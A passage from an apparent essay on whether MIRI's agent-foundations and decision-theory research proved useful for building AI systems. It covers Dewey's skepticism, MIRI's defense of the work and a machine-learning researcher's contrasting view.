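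Dewey looked for cases where a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped someone explain, repair or design a real one, and found none. Even AIXI, the best-known description of this kind, had at most inspired people. Dewey also saw little enthusiasm among the computer scientists who reviewed five of MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy. Training systems on human demonstrations and feedback seemed more promising to him.

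On the design of AI systems, Dewey's doubts have held up well. Developers came to rely on human examples and feedback, and the theorem, datasets and experiments above don't depend on a complete description of good reasoning. Dewey also thought that MIRI's decision theory was a very significant step forward for philosophy, whatever its use in engineering. That fits what happened later, since the research reached the laboratories as a set of problems and arguments.

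MIRI's defenders had never promised that the work would produce algorithms, and a MIRI staff member explained that the aim was not to make AI systems "decision-theoretic". The staff member argued that confusion about counterfactuals was a sign that people didn't understand good reasoning, and that developers without that understanding would be "flying blind". Someone who didn't know probability theory might, with enough trial and error, build a machine that reasons about probabilities, but they would have trouble predicting which designs would work or finding out why one had failed. Soares compared the work to learning about gravity before designing a rocket.

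By that standard, the experiment on Kimi counts slightly in their favor. Someone who knew the literature could predict that training against copies would favor defection, and could know which change in the model's stated views to look for. But this knowledge came from the distinction between CDT and EDT, and required no definition of a logical counterfactual. The standard is also easy to meet, because almost any useful idea about agents can count as a clearer concept. A better test would be whether understanding counterfactuals helped developers avoid a mistake in a real system, and none of the work above includes such a case.

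After *Embedded Agency* appeared, a safety researcher who had chosen machine learning gave a different reason for not switching to decision theory. The researcher expected updateless decision theory and logical induction to help no more with the first powerful AI systems than they had with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. A colleague objected that probability theory and game theory had helped people build such programs, and that a successful theory of embedded agents might do the same. The researcher agreed that this was possible but doubted it would happen in time. The researcher thought it better to make the first powerful systems safe by working directly on machine learning, and then use those systems to solve the problems of agent foundations. That last step has begun on a small scale, with GPT-6 Astra's improvement to Kosoy and Pathak's learning algorithm.
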